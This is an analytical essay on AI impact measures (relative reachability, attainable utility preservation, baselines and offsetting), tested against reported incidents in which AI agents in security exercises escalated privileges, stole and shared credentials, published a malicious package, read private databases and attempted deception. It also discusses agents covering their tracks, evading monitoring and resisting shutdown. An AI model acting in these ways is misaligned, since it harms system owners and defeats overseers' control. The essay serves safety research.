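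*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) extends the reachability approach somewhat, starting from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent gets extra reward for staying able to do possible future tasks that would also have been possible under the baseline. In deterministic environments, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

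They then trained a small neural network to estimate the extra reward from samples of ten possible goals. They tested it on a puzzle where the agent collects coins and can trap boxes on the way. With two boxes, the exact method caused no side effects and the network averaged 0.53 side effects per episode, compared with 2 for an agent without the extra reward. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, while the network averaged 1.04, compared with 3. The approximation removed about two thirds to three quarters of the side effects, but the puzzle is far simpler than a cyber range.

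Later work has mostly borrowed the broader idea of reversibility. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a learned measure of reachability that gives reversible steps no penalty. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with a mechanism that rolls back bad steps. It reports over 99 per cent fewer catastrophic failures in two benchmark environments, but leaves deep neural networks to future work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) discusses relative reachability but builds on AUP.

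### The penalty on an intruder

Estimating the penalty for an intrusion requires reasoning from the definition. The estimate here uses a conventional description of the network, which covers files, accounts and running services but not what people know.

Lasting damage should produce a clear penalty. If an agent destroys the only copy of a database, every state containing that data becomes unreachable. A temporary outage, such as the one OpenAI's agents caused on its package service, is like the vase that someone can mend. The agent can reach the restored state by waiting for staff to restart the service, so it doesn't have to do the repair itself. The undiscounted penalty is therefore zero. The discounted penalty is small if $\gamma_r$ is close to 1, and it disappears when the service returns.

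Gaining access makes more states reachable and closes off few or none, so the penalty is close to zero. It would be close to zero even for the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's responders had to remove. AUP, by contrast, is designed to count gains in ability. Accounts, messages and files left behind add little to the relative reachability penalty as long as the agent or somebody else can delete them. The malicious package on PyPI is less clear, since removing it from the registry did not undo whatever it had done on the 15 systems that ran it.

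Disclosure is the most serious gap in the penalty. When Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, the rows stayed where they were. Reading or copying them leaves the server able to reach practically every state it could reach before. If the state description includes the agent's own disk, the agent can delete its copy and return to the earlier state. Even copying private data to a public repository looks reversible, because someone can take the repository down. Readers will still know what they read, but the state description leaves that out. The penalty misses deception for the same reason, because deception changes what people believe.

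Relative reachability can also rank actions in the wrong order. In the Hugging Face incident, it would penalize the objecting agents more than the agents copying the data if what the objecting agents destroyed was hard to restore.

Another problem is that the formula measures which states the agent can reach, and the owner may not be able to reach the same ones. If an agent changes the password on someone's account, the owner is locked out, but the agent's own options barely change because it knows the new password and can restore the old one. Similarly, the formula gives an intruder that deletes a file a reason to take the data first, because keeping a copy leaves the original state within reach and lowers the penalty.

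Recent work on language-model agents has run into related difficulties when classifying actions by whether someone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the state of the world from what the agent has learned, and treats an action that leaves the world unchanged as never needing reversal. What the agent has learned can always be deleted from its context, the text the model is working from. This approach is reasonable for an assistant reading its user's own files, but it would classify an intruder's reading of a stranger's database as having no effect.

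*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) handles disclosure better. It sorts agents' tool calls into five classes and sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider having seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deliberately sending content to outsiders therefore goes in the highest class, even if the sender can delete the message. Read-only tools generally go in the lowest class. Under an added rule, once the agent has read something, any call that could send data out goes in the highest class unless every destination is on an approved list. This rule protects data that the agent was allowed to read, but an intruder is itself the outsider, so the disclosure happens when it reads.

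Even for ordinary tools, the classes are hard to assign. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and the reviewed ratings matched the draft classification for 75 of 148 tools. Some disagreements were about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. Restoring an earlier state can also cause damage. In the researchers' database experiments, removing a table that an agent had created could make the database look exactly as it had before, but also erase a row that someone had since added.

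Checking reversibility can also reduce performance. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) blocked an agent's call unless hand-written rules supplied a good enough way to reverse it. They tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service, mainly for weaker models on the airline tasks, and stronger models often did worse. Kang and colleagues add that their score measures recoverability, not safety or the user's authorization. This is a large omission for an agent doing offensive security, because copying the same file may be part of its assignment on one server but exceed its authorization on another.

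### Including knowledge in the state

The best reply to the disclosure problem is that it comes from the description of the state, so the formula doesn't need to change. If the state records who knows what, disclosing a secret is like breaking the vase. If "no outsider knows the secret" replaces "vase intact" in the four-state example, and an outsider who learns the secret never forgets it, disclosure makes two of the four states unreachable and the undiscounted penalty is again 0.5. A stolen password is more like a vase that can be mended, because its owner can change it, but changing a private medical record doesn't make the stolen copy worthless.

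*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) provides a theory for this. It defines an epistemic side effect as a change in what people or other agents know or believe that the agent's objective did not explicitly call for. They may gain a false belief, lose knowledge or gain a true belief, which can be harmful when it reveals private information. The definition covers both the disclosures in the incidents and the attempts to deceive the maintainers in AISI's tests. A penalty on changed beliefs might still be small in the AISI case, since the maintainers did not believe the agent's story.

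Klassen and colleagues gave a robot extra reward according to how well a person could be expected to do afterwards, given what that person had been able to observe. They did this instead of using relative reachability, which they describe as concerned with the agent's own future abilities. In a simulated kitchen, the robot could leave a cupboard open, revealing food that a person would not realize had gone off. An ordinary robot and one that considered the person's interests but assumed the person could see everything both left the cupboard open, and the person ate the food and became ill. Only the robot that took account of what the person did not know closed the cupboard. It also avoided leaving the person worse off in the other four experiments.

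In the small demonstration, the researchers wrote the person's possible strategies by hand, and the robot could observe the whole kitchen. Their method can't penalize a false belief directly, only a belief that leads the person to do worse. They list three open problems: how to represent beliefs explicitly, how to decide which changes in belief to avoid, and how to model people who forget or fail to draw conclusions. Beliefs are also mostly hidden, so an agent would often have to guess whether anyone had read what it posted.

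The richer state also makes the calculation much larger. Recording whether each of ten people knows each of twenty secrets gives $2^{200}$ combinations, or about $10^{60}$, before the description includes any files. Grouping people and secrets would reduce the number, but someone would have to choose the groups.

Unlike in the kitchen, an agent retrieving a flag has to learn a secret, so a penalty on new knowledge also penalizes the assigned task. A designer could give zero weight to secrets on the exercise network and a high weight to all others. The designer would only need to state the scope, not list all the world's secrets. But the agent would then have to work out which network a secret belongs to, and models in the Anthropic and AISI incidents repeatedly got this kind of question wrong.

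## Attainable utility preservation: penalizing changes in ability

Relative reachability gives almost no penalty to an intruder that gains access, because access closes off few states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals, including improvements. An intruder that obtains an administrator's password can do many things it could not do before, so AUP can penalize it even if it never uses the password.

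### The formula

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each written as a reward function. The agent does not pursue these goals, which serve only to measure what it could do. For auxiliary goal i, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could expect under that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best to achieve goal i. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues add up the absolute differences between acting and doing nothing, divide by a scale, and subtract the result from the task reward:

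$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The formula needs the scale because rewards have no natural unit. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten would not change the best way to achieve any of the goals, but would make the unscaled penalty ten times as large.

Suppose two auxiliary goals each have a value of 1 if the agent does nothing, and an action raises one value to 1.5 and lowers the other to 0.5. The absolute differences add up to 1, and dividing by the scale of 2 gives a scaled penalty of 0.5. With λ at 0.67, the default in the first experiments, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.34. The scaled penalty would be 0.25 if only losses counted, and zero if the gain could cancel the loss.

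Relative reachability is a special case of this approach. It has one auxiliary goal for every state, which rewards the agent for reaching that state, and it penalizes only losses of ability. With AUP, the designer can choose a few goals, so the agent doesn't have to estimate reachability between every pair of states.

The scale affects gains and losses differently. If auxiliary rewards are never negative, the agent can't lose more ability than it has, so the scaled penalty for a pure loss is at most 1, but the penalty for a gain has no such limit. If the auxiliary values total 0.1 under inaction and an action raises the total to 1, the scaled penalty is 9. A later action that raises the total from 1 to 1.9 adds the same amount of ability, but its scaled penalty is 0.9. An intruder would therefore be penalized most for its first access and less for what it added later. This is a problem if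 the first access is the assigned one.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 blog post in which Turner proposed AUP, instead divided the penalty by the impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. It used the smallest non-zero value of that impact calculated so far, so the unit would not grow as the agent became more capable.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Designers don't mind if an agent gets better at what they really want, but they also have to be able to correct it, so Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can't achieve any goal, so its auxiliary values under inaction are low. Hiding from the operators would raise all these values. A measure that counts only losses wouldn't penalize hiding, whereas AUP can penalize it heavily.

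The 2018 post describes two ways an action can change what an agent can achieve. Spending resources on one goal leaves less for others, and acquiring resources that are useful for almost anything makes most goals easier. The post also proves that any action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal changes its ability to achieve at least one other. The proof covers every goal that a computer could evaluate, but a practical version of AUP uses a few goals, and the proof doesn't guarantee that any of those will be affected.

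Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, develop the link with power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They calculate it, with some adjustments, as the average value the agent could attain across those goals. For example, a person gains power from having money and loses it when physically restrained. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorems concern agents that act optimally, and the paper leaves learned behaviour to future work.

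If power and the AUP penalty are measured over the same goals, then, leaving the adjustments aside, any rise in power also produces a penalty, because an average can't change by more than the average size of the individual changes. But an agent can also incur a penalty without becoming more powerful. In the example with two goals, it gets better at one and worse at the other, so it is penalized even though the average value stays at 1.

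Both measures depend on the choice of goals. If every goal rewarded the agent for being switched off, an agent that was off would have the most power. Counting gains in ability toward the penalty does not solve power-seeking either. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and states that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

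Later proposals treat gains in ability in different ways. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses auxiliary goals in a term for caution and adds separate terms for obeying commands and keeping the off-switch within reach. All of these terms take strict priority over the task, so an agent can't trade them for task reward as it can under AUP. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the comparison with doing nothing but penalizes only negative changes. Much like relative reachability, it would therefore not penalize an intruder for gaining new access.

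### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds. In each, the agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 if it caused a particular side effect:

- **Crate:** pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck.
- **Person:** bumping into someone who is pacing back and forth.
- **Off-switch:** disabling the switch that would shut the agent down.
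- **Vase:** putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, where it breaks.
- **Pallet:** blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

For each trial, the researchers generated 30 auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The main AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A simpler version learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
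|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with planning, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch world is the closest of the five to the security incidents, because a control stands between the agent and its reward. An agent that leaves the switch alone shuts down before it can reach the goal, so the best possible outcome is to fail the task. AUP with planning left the switch alone. The version without planning did not, because it compared each action with only one step of inaction. Shutdown was two steps away, so the agent could still disable the switch after one idle step, and disabling it immediately seemed to change little.

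Relative reachability failed in the off-switch world because it ignores gains, and in the vase world because of its baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it counted gains and used AUP's baseline. The results are therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for using auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues also devised the off-switch world, which tests a property they had built AUP to have.

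Random goals worked too, which is more surprising, and about five were enough in the crate world. The researchers suggest that being able to achieve one goal tends to go along with being able to achieve many others. For example, spilled paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. If this is generally true, a designer doesn't have to find the goal that captures what people care about.

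The penalty weight, λ, could still stop the agent from completing its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing else, so the scaled penalty for finishing was 1. When λ was above 1, the weighted penalty exceeded the reward for finishing, so the agent never finished.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The paper said that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. A year later, Turner and colleagues applied AUP to such environments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

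Their agent moved around the grid, creating or destroying cells for reward. The reward did not depend on green cells, so damage to green patterns counted as a side effect. The researchers scored this damage by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted.

Giving each state a random reward was impractical because there were billions of possible states. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could maximize this reward, then 3.9 million steps training on the task with the AUP penalty as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The hardest task used a slightly different schedule.

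The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm, known as PPO, trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Destroy red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while yellow cells spawn at random | 39% | 111% |

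AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented side effects better than AUP in two of the three tasks without random spawning. But the agent earned less reward with that penalty, and usually none in the task with random spawning.

Using more auxiliary goals had helped in the grid worlds, but in SafeLife agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the main comparison, the agents faced the same levels they had trained on, which is an easier test than unfamiliar levels.

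Experiments in SafeLife showed in 2020 that AUP could work outside tiny grids, but they are weaker evidence about computer networks. Turner and colleagues noted that some environments have no action equivalent to doing nothing, that the auxiliary values might not reflect distant effects, and that nobody had yet evaluated AUP where the agent sees only part of its environment. An intruder usually sees only what its commands return. The malicious package in one of the three Anthropic incidents ran on machines the model had never encountered, and an estimate based on the model's own surroundings could easily have missed those machines. AUP also shapes what the agent has learned by the end of training, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

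*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which adapts AUP for newer systems, lists three other limitations of the original method. The original AUP requires the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and provides no guarantee about how often violations will occur.

### Access as a gain in ability

Applying the AUP formula to the incidents is again a matter of inference.

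An episode from the training of the model that drove the Hugging Face incident shows how AUP differs from relative reachability. According to OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site's interface had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, gave itself full administrator access to the machine, and changed the time. It received a positive reward for this. Relative reachability would give the episode almost no penalty, because the requested change was a single timestamp that anyone could change back. AUP could give it a large penalty, because an administrator can do far more with a machine than an ordinary user can.

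The same reasoning applies to the incident. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their test environment. The next day, an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users. Agents also expanded what they could do by creating administrator accounts and gaining footholds on production machines. In principle, AUP would penalize each of these gains when it happens, before the agent uses it. It would equally penalize gaining access that the assignment called for.

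The penalty for gaining administrator rights depends on the auxiliary goals. Those rights make it easier to keep a service running or read files on many machines, but not to print a certain word. The random goal that worked in SafeLife was based on images of a board where everything of interest was visible, and no comparable evidence supports random goals based on the text that an intrusion agent sees. Turner and colleagues speculated that a few goals related to the task might work better when an agent sees only part of its environment. They gave the example of training an agent to handle vases, then to clean and then to operate equipment, and using those skills as auxiliary goals in its next job.

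AUP may also give lower penalties to more skilled intruders, because the auxiliary values already include everything an agent could do if it tried, including breaking in. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for reading a file on a protected server, and γ is 0.996, as in the grid worlds. If an agent has no way in and then finds a password that lets it read the file in one step, the value rises from 0 to almost 1. If another agent already knows how to break in within five steps, its value is about 0.98 before it starts. Doing nothing for one step only delays the break-in, so the unscaled penalties for all five steps total about 0.02. Both agents end up able to read the file, but the penalty is about 50 times as large for the one that found the password. Planning further ahead would not remove the difference unless someone was likely to fix the weakness in the meantime.

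The formula may also penalize only some of the incidents' other effects. Stolen passwords increase what an agent can do, but a stranger's private records usually don't, so AUP could miss much of the harm from Claude Opus 4.7's access to the database. Deception can add to the penalty if it leads to access. Because the auxiliary values are expected values, an attempt to get malicious code into a project would raise them according to its estimated chance of success, even if the maintainers later refused the code, as they did in the AISI incident. An outage would count as a loss if the agent needed the service for its auxiliary goals.

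### Whose ability counts

AUP measures what the agent can do, although people care about what happens to them. *Towards a New Impact Measure* acknowledges that impact could instead be defined by what humanity can achieve. It uses the agent's ability as a proxy because humanity's ability is complicated to formalize and, according to the post, because the proxy leads to better behaviour.

In an intrusion, the proxy can miss the difference between a minor and a serious harm. As with relative reachability, an agent that changes an account's password locks the owner out but hardly alters its own options, so AUP gives about the same penalty as it would for leaving the password alone. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) proves a general result: if neither an agent's objective nor the information it receives depends on what happens to the person affected, relabelling which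 outcomes are harmful doesn't change what the agent learns. AUP meets this condition unless at least one of its auxiliary goals depends on the owner.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) measures the abilities of others directly. It defines a plan as having a side effect on another agent if that agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. For example, a robot that finishes its work still holding the only screwdriver may benefit, but it leaves everyone else who needs the screwdriver worse off.

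In Klassen and colleagues' main example, a robot truck leaves oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. If the truck drives straight to a factory, it cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. With equal weights, this plan scores three lost goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well leaves only one goal out of reach. They also have a stricter measure, based on whether others can still reach their goals in the way they had planned. Hijacking an account might pass the first measure if the owner can recover it through customer support, but it would fail the stricter one because the owner's usual password no longer works.

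This approach handles lockouts and destroyed data better than AUP does. But it requires a list of the other agents and what they might want, and its examples assume that the others act only after the robot has finished. It also counts only losses, so if an intruder copies a database, the score is zero because the owner can still do everything as before.

The agent's own ability is a reasonable measure of unauthorized access. An owner usually wants sole control of a system, and an intruder's new ability to use it is a fair sign that the owner has lost sole control. AUP is much less suited to judging how badly the owner has been harmed.

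### When other systems hold the ability

Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, raised a different objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. AUP measures only what the agent itself could do. If the agent creates or assists another system that it doesn't fully control, that system can become powerful without adding to the agent's penalty. The agent does have to give up full control of that system, because any system it could direct at will would count as part of its own ability. More generally, the penalty depends on the agent's possible future actions, so the agent can reduce it by limiting those actions in advance.

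Adding the other system's abilities to the calculation is difficult. Armstrong compares such a system to a rolling boulder. We can ask what the agent would achieve if it pursued a different goal, but the question makes no sense for a boulder, and it may make little more sense for a machine with fixed instructions. Armstrong concludes that the problem undermines AUP more than relative reachability. AUP is supposed to keep the agent from becoming too powerful, and a powerful helper defeats that purpose. Under relative reachability, which is meant to preserve the agent's ability to reach many states, the agent must still preserve that ability when it has a helper.

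This problem may not be fatal. The demonstrations use toy worlds, and an agent with many auxiliary goals would have to satisfy many constraints at once to escape the penalty, though Armstrong expects a capable agent to manage it. In the comments on the post, one reader argued that AUP can't distinguish a helper from a human bystander and that a robust measure would have to include details of its particular environment. Turner replied that simple measures already scaled well to complex environments. The SafeLife experiments only partly support his reply, because the agent in them had no other agent to pass an ability to.

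The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared abilities with one another on a large scale. Unlike the agents in Armstrong's case, they had not created one another, and no impact penalty gave them a reason to delegate. The agent that found the 14 credentials checked that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials on the message board for others to use. Under the formula, finding the credentials would raise that agent's penalty, but posting them would add little or nothing, because the agent could already use them. The agents that read the post would gain the ability to use the credentials, so the penalty would have to apply to those agents too.

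One agent acted as a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues found that it reasoned it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. AUP could count the abilities of agents that did what the coordinator asked as part of the coordinator's own. There would be less reason to count the abilities of agents that merely read its findings and acted independently.

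Other agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to help the group learn. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for volunteers with little working budget left. AUP might discourage such experiments, because it also penalizes losing ability. An agent near the end of its budget has little left to lose, but the formula divides the loss by what the agent could still have achieved if it had done nothing. Losing all of that would therefore carry the same scaled penalty as for an agent that had just started.

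## The baseline: what the agent's actions are compared with

Relative reachability and AUP both measure a difference between two states of the world, so a designer must choose which state to compare the agent's results with. Suppose an intrusion agent has worked for ten hours on a network that other people also use. The starting-state baseline is the network's condition when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the condition the network would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the condition it would be in if the agent had worked as it did but skipped its latest command. Krakovna and colleagues write these states as $s_0$, $s_t^{(0)}$ and $s_t^{(t-1)}$, where the number in brackets is the number of steps the agent takes before it starts doing nothing.

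Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about why the world suits the people in it. The starting state is a good baseline if people have already arranged things as they want them. Inaction from the start is a good baseline if processes already under way will keep things as people want them. Stepwise inaction allows for people who keep adjusting to what the agent does. A working network seems to fit the stepwise assumption best, since its staff react to intruders they notice.

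Armstrong and Levinstein used a stricter version of inaction, in which nobody ever switches the AI on. To give that event a real probability, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Later researchers mostly use as their baseline an agent that is on but always chooses to do nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the two baselines can differ, because an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings.

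### Interference and offsetting

A starting-state baseline can penalize an agent for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who will eat it, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt first. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent without a penalty usually left the dish alone, but agents using relative reachability or AUP with the starting-state baseline took it. Because the dish existed at the start, these agents would have incurred a penalty once the person ate it.

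This is called interference, where the agent stops a change that others are causing, for reasons unrelated to its task. Turner and colleagues also saw it when an AUP agent with the starting-state baseline stopped a pallet on its way to a person.

In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues turned this into a formal test. They remove the task reward, leaving only the extra reward for avoiding side effects. If any behaviour then scores better than the baseline behaviour, the agent has an incentive to interfere. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode under their exact method and averaged 0.64 interferences per episode under the neural-network version. Adding an inaction baseline reduced the averages to 0 and 0.05, respectively.

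Inaction from the start has a different fault, which appears when the agent's task is to take a vase off the belt before it breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that rescues it is penalized for every step it stays intact. Suppose the weighted penalty is one point per step and 15 steps remain. Leaving the vase safe incurs a penalty of 15 points, while putting it back on the belt incurs only the two or three points that accumulate before it breaks. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back to break. This is called offsetting, which means that the agent undoes its own earlier effects, including in this case the one it was asked to bring about.

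Discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline produced this behaviour in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, and AUP with the same baseline produced it in Turner and colleagues' experiments. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided it when it penalised only losses of reachability. The agent can always put a rescued vase back on the belt, so the rescue makes no states unreachable and there is no penalty to avoid by putting it back.

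Restoring a system after a security test is a form of offsetting. It is good practice, and an inaction baseline would reward an agent for doing it. But the penalty depends only on how closely the system, as the measure describes it, matches the baseline, and it may match because the agent hid what it had done rather than repaired it. Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting as an agent covering up its tracks. If the owner discovers the agent's actions and investigates, the investigation is another change that would not have happened without the agent, so the penalty is lower if the owner never finds out. Armstrong and Levinstein considered defining low impact as being undetectable to an ideal observer with access to all the evidence at some later time, perhaps fifty years on. Evaluators have only ordinary monitoring, and a penalty based on what that monitoring detects would reward an agent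 for evading it.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the safe vase is part of the next baseline, so the penalty for moving it applies only once, when the agent earns the reward. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, relative reachability and AUP with this baseline behaved well in both conveyor-belt worlds.

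### Harm that arrives later

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, because it includes the delayed effects of the agent's earlier actions. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. The vase is therefore broken in both the actual state and the baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for breaking it.

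To catch such effects, researchers run two simulations, one from the state after the agent's action and one from the state after doing nothing. The agent does nothing from then on in both, and the researchers compare the results. These simulations are called inaction rollouts. The vase breaks only in the rollout that follows the drop.

Without rollouts, the error can be large, as Turner and colleagues show for their off-switch world. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, a one-step comparison gives an unscaled penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, while a comparison with actual shutdown gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996.

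Their planning agents compared the two rollouts at a single point, nine steps after the start of the episode, so they would have missed anything that happened after that. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every future step. For a source of value x, such as the reachability of one state, they calculate

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

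where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after k further steps of inaction. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to 1. If an action permanently destroys something k steps later, the steps after the loss carry a total weight of $\gamma^k$. With γ at 0.99, harm that arrives after 10 steps counts for about 90 per cent of its full value, after 100 steps for about 37 per cent, and after 500 for less than 1 per cent.

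Rollouts also assume that the agent stops acting, even if it is partway through something. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. It can't prepare to land in the rollout, so the simulation shows a fall that would not really happen. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually go on to do. With an intruder, a rollout can miss harm instead, since a stolen password does no damage in a simulation where nobody uses it. AUP can still register the password itself as a gain in ability.

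Even a perfect rollout may give an agent no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs a penalty when it opens the door. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, and the agent has no incentive to close the door. A measure that counts gains as well as losses could even penalize it for closing the door, because saving the vase changes the expected outcome.

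Comparing with inaction from the start gives the right result here, because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had stayed at home. Each baseline therefore fails in one of the three examples, at least with discounted measures.

| Baseline | Sushi that a person will eat | Vase the agent has rescued | Door the agent has opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it away | Leaves it safe | Closes it |
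| Inaction from the start | Leaves it | Puts it back to break | Closes it |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Leaves it | Leaves it safe | Leaves it open |

Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it, because opening the door was only a means to reach the shop, whereas saving the vase from the belt was the task itself. Krakovna and colleagues recommend inaction from the start as the baseline and propose using the task reward to protect the task's results. If the agent earned reward for as long as the vase was intact, rather than only once for moving it, it would lose that reward by putting the vase back on the belt.

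Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with completing the task. Many tasks have no distinct finished state. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They consider offsetting unsolved and suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task from the agent's other effects, so that the agent may undo only those other effects. They suggest this for tasks with a clear goal state and leave the problem open for other tasks.

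The objection about shutdown seems serious for a capture-the-flag test. An agent rewarded for as long as it kept its access would have a reason to resist removal, which is worse than having no reason to clean up. A single reward for returning the flag avoids this problem. The agent also can't offset returning the flag, because it can't take the flag back once the evaluators have it.

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore includes a crash, and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues note that measuring against inaction from the start doesn't always avoid this problem, because an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. An intruding agent can create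 a similar problem by starting a scan that continues in the background. If it then does nothing, the scan keeps running, so the next stepwise baseline includes whatever the scan disrupts.

### Limiting its own future

Armstrong found a problem that changing the baseline does not solve. In one example, a robot earns reward for standing on a blue button, and its only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red one. The direct route to the blue button takes the robot closer to the red button and then further away. This changes how quickly it could reach the red button, which adds to its AUP penalty. If the robot can block itself from moving south, toward the red button, for a certain number of turns, it incurs one penalty for doing so. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because its position no longer affects how soon it could reach the red button.

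Armstrong calls this dynamic inconsistency: the agent will give up reward now to restrict what it can do later. An agent that expected to be tempted might sensibly do this, but this robot never intended to go to the red button and restricts itself only to change the calculation. Armstrong traces the problem to measures, such as AUP and relative reachability, that depend on the best the agent could do, and shows that it can arise with all three baselines.

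Some restriction on an intruding agent would be welcome, since an agent that settled for a limited account when it could have had an administrator's would be less dangerous. The restriction is much less useful if it expires or if the agent can get around it in a way the impact measure doesn't count.

### A published package and a live network

How the baselines apply to the incidents is again an inference from their definitions. The malicious package on PyPI is a clear case of delayed harm. No outside machine had changed when Claude Mythos 5 published it, but other people's systems downloaded and ran it over the following hour. A one-step comparison would count only the new package, because the later installations would be part of the baseline.

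Rollouts could catch the installations, but the result would depend on how long a step lasts. With γ at 0.99, damage an hour later would count for about 55 per cent of its full value if each step lasted a minute, and for practically nothing if each step lasted a second. A designer can raise γ, but the agent then has to predict further ahead. The agent would also have had to predict that strangers would install the package, but Mythos 5 mistook the scanners that installed it for scripted actors.

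As in the door example, the stepwise baseline would give the agent no reason to withdraw the package once it was public, even if it saw the installations begin. A baseline of inaction from the start would give it a reason, because each further machine that ran the package would move the world further from one in which the agent had never published it. This advantage depends on the agent recognizing that the machines are real.

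Live networks create the reverse problem, because much of what changes has nothing to do with the agent. People send messages, programs write logs and administrators install updates. A starting-state baseline would count all of these changes, which could give an agent a reason to stop people from using their own systems. An evaluator might not notice this flaw during development, because a typical capture-the-flag network has no users or defenders, and little changes unless the agent changes it. The starting state and inaction from the start are almost the same baseline there, but they differ on the live systems where agents overreached.

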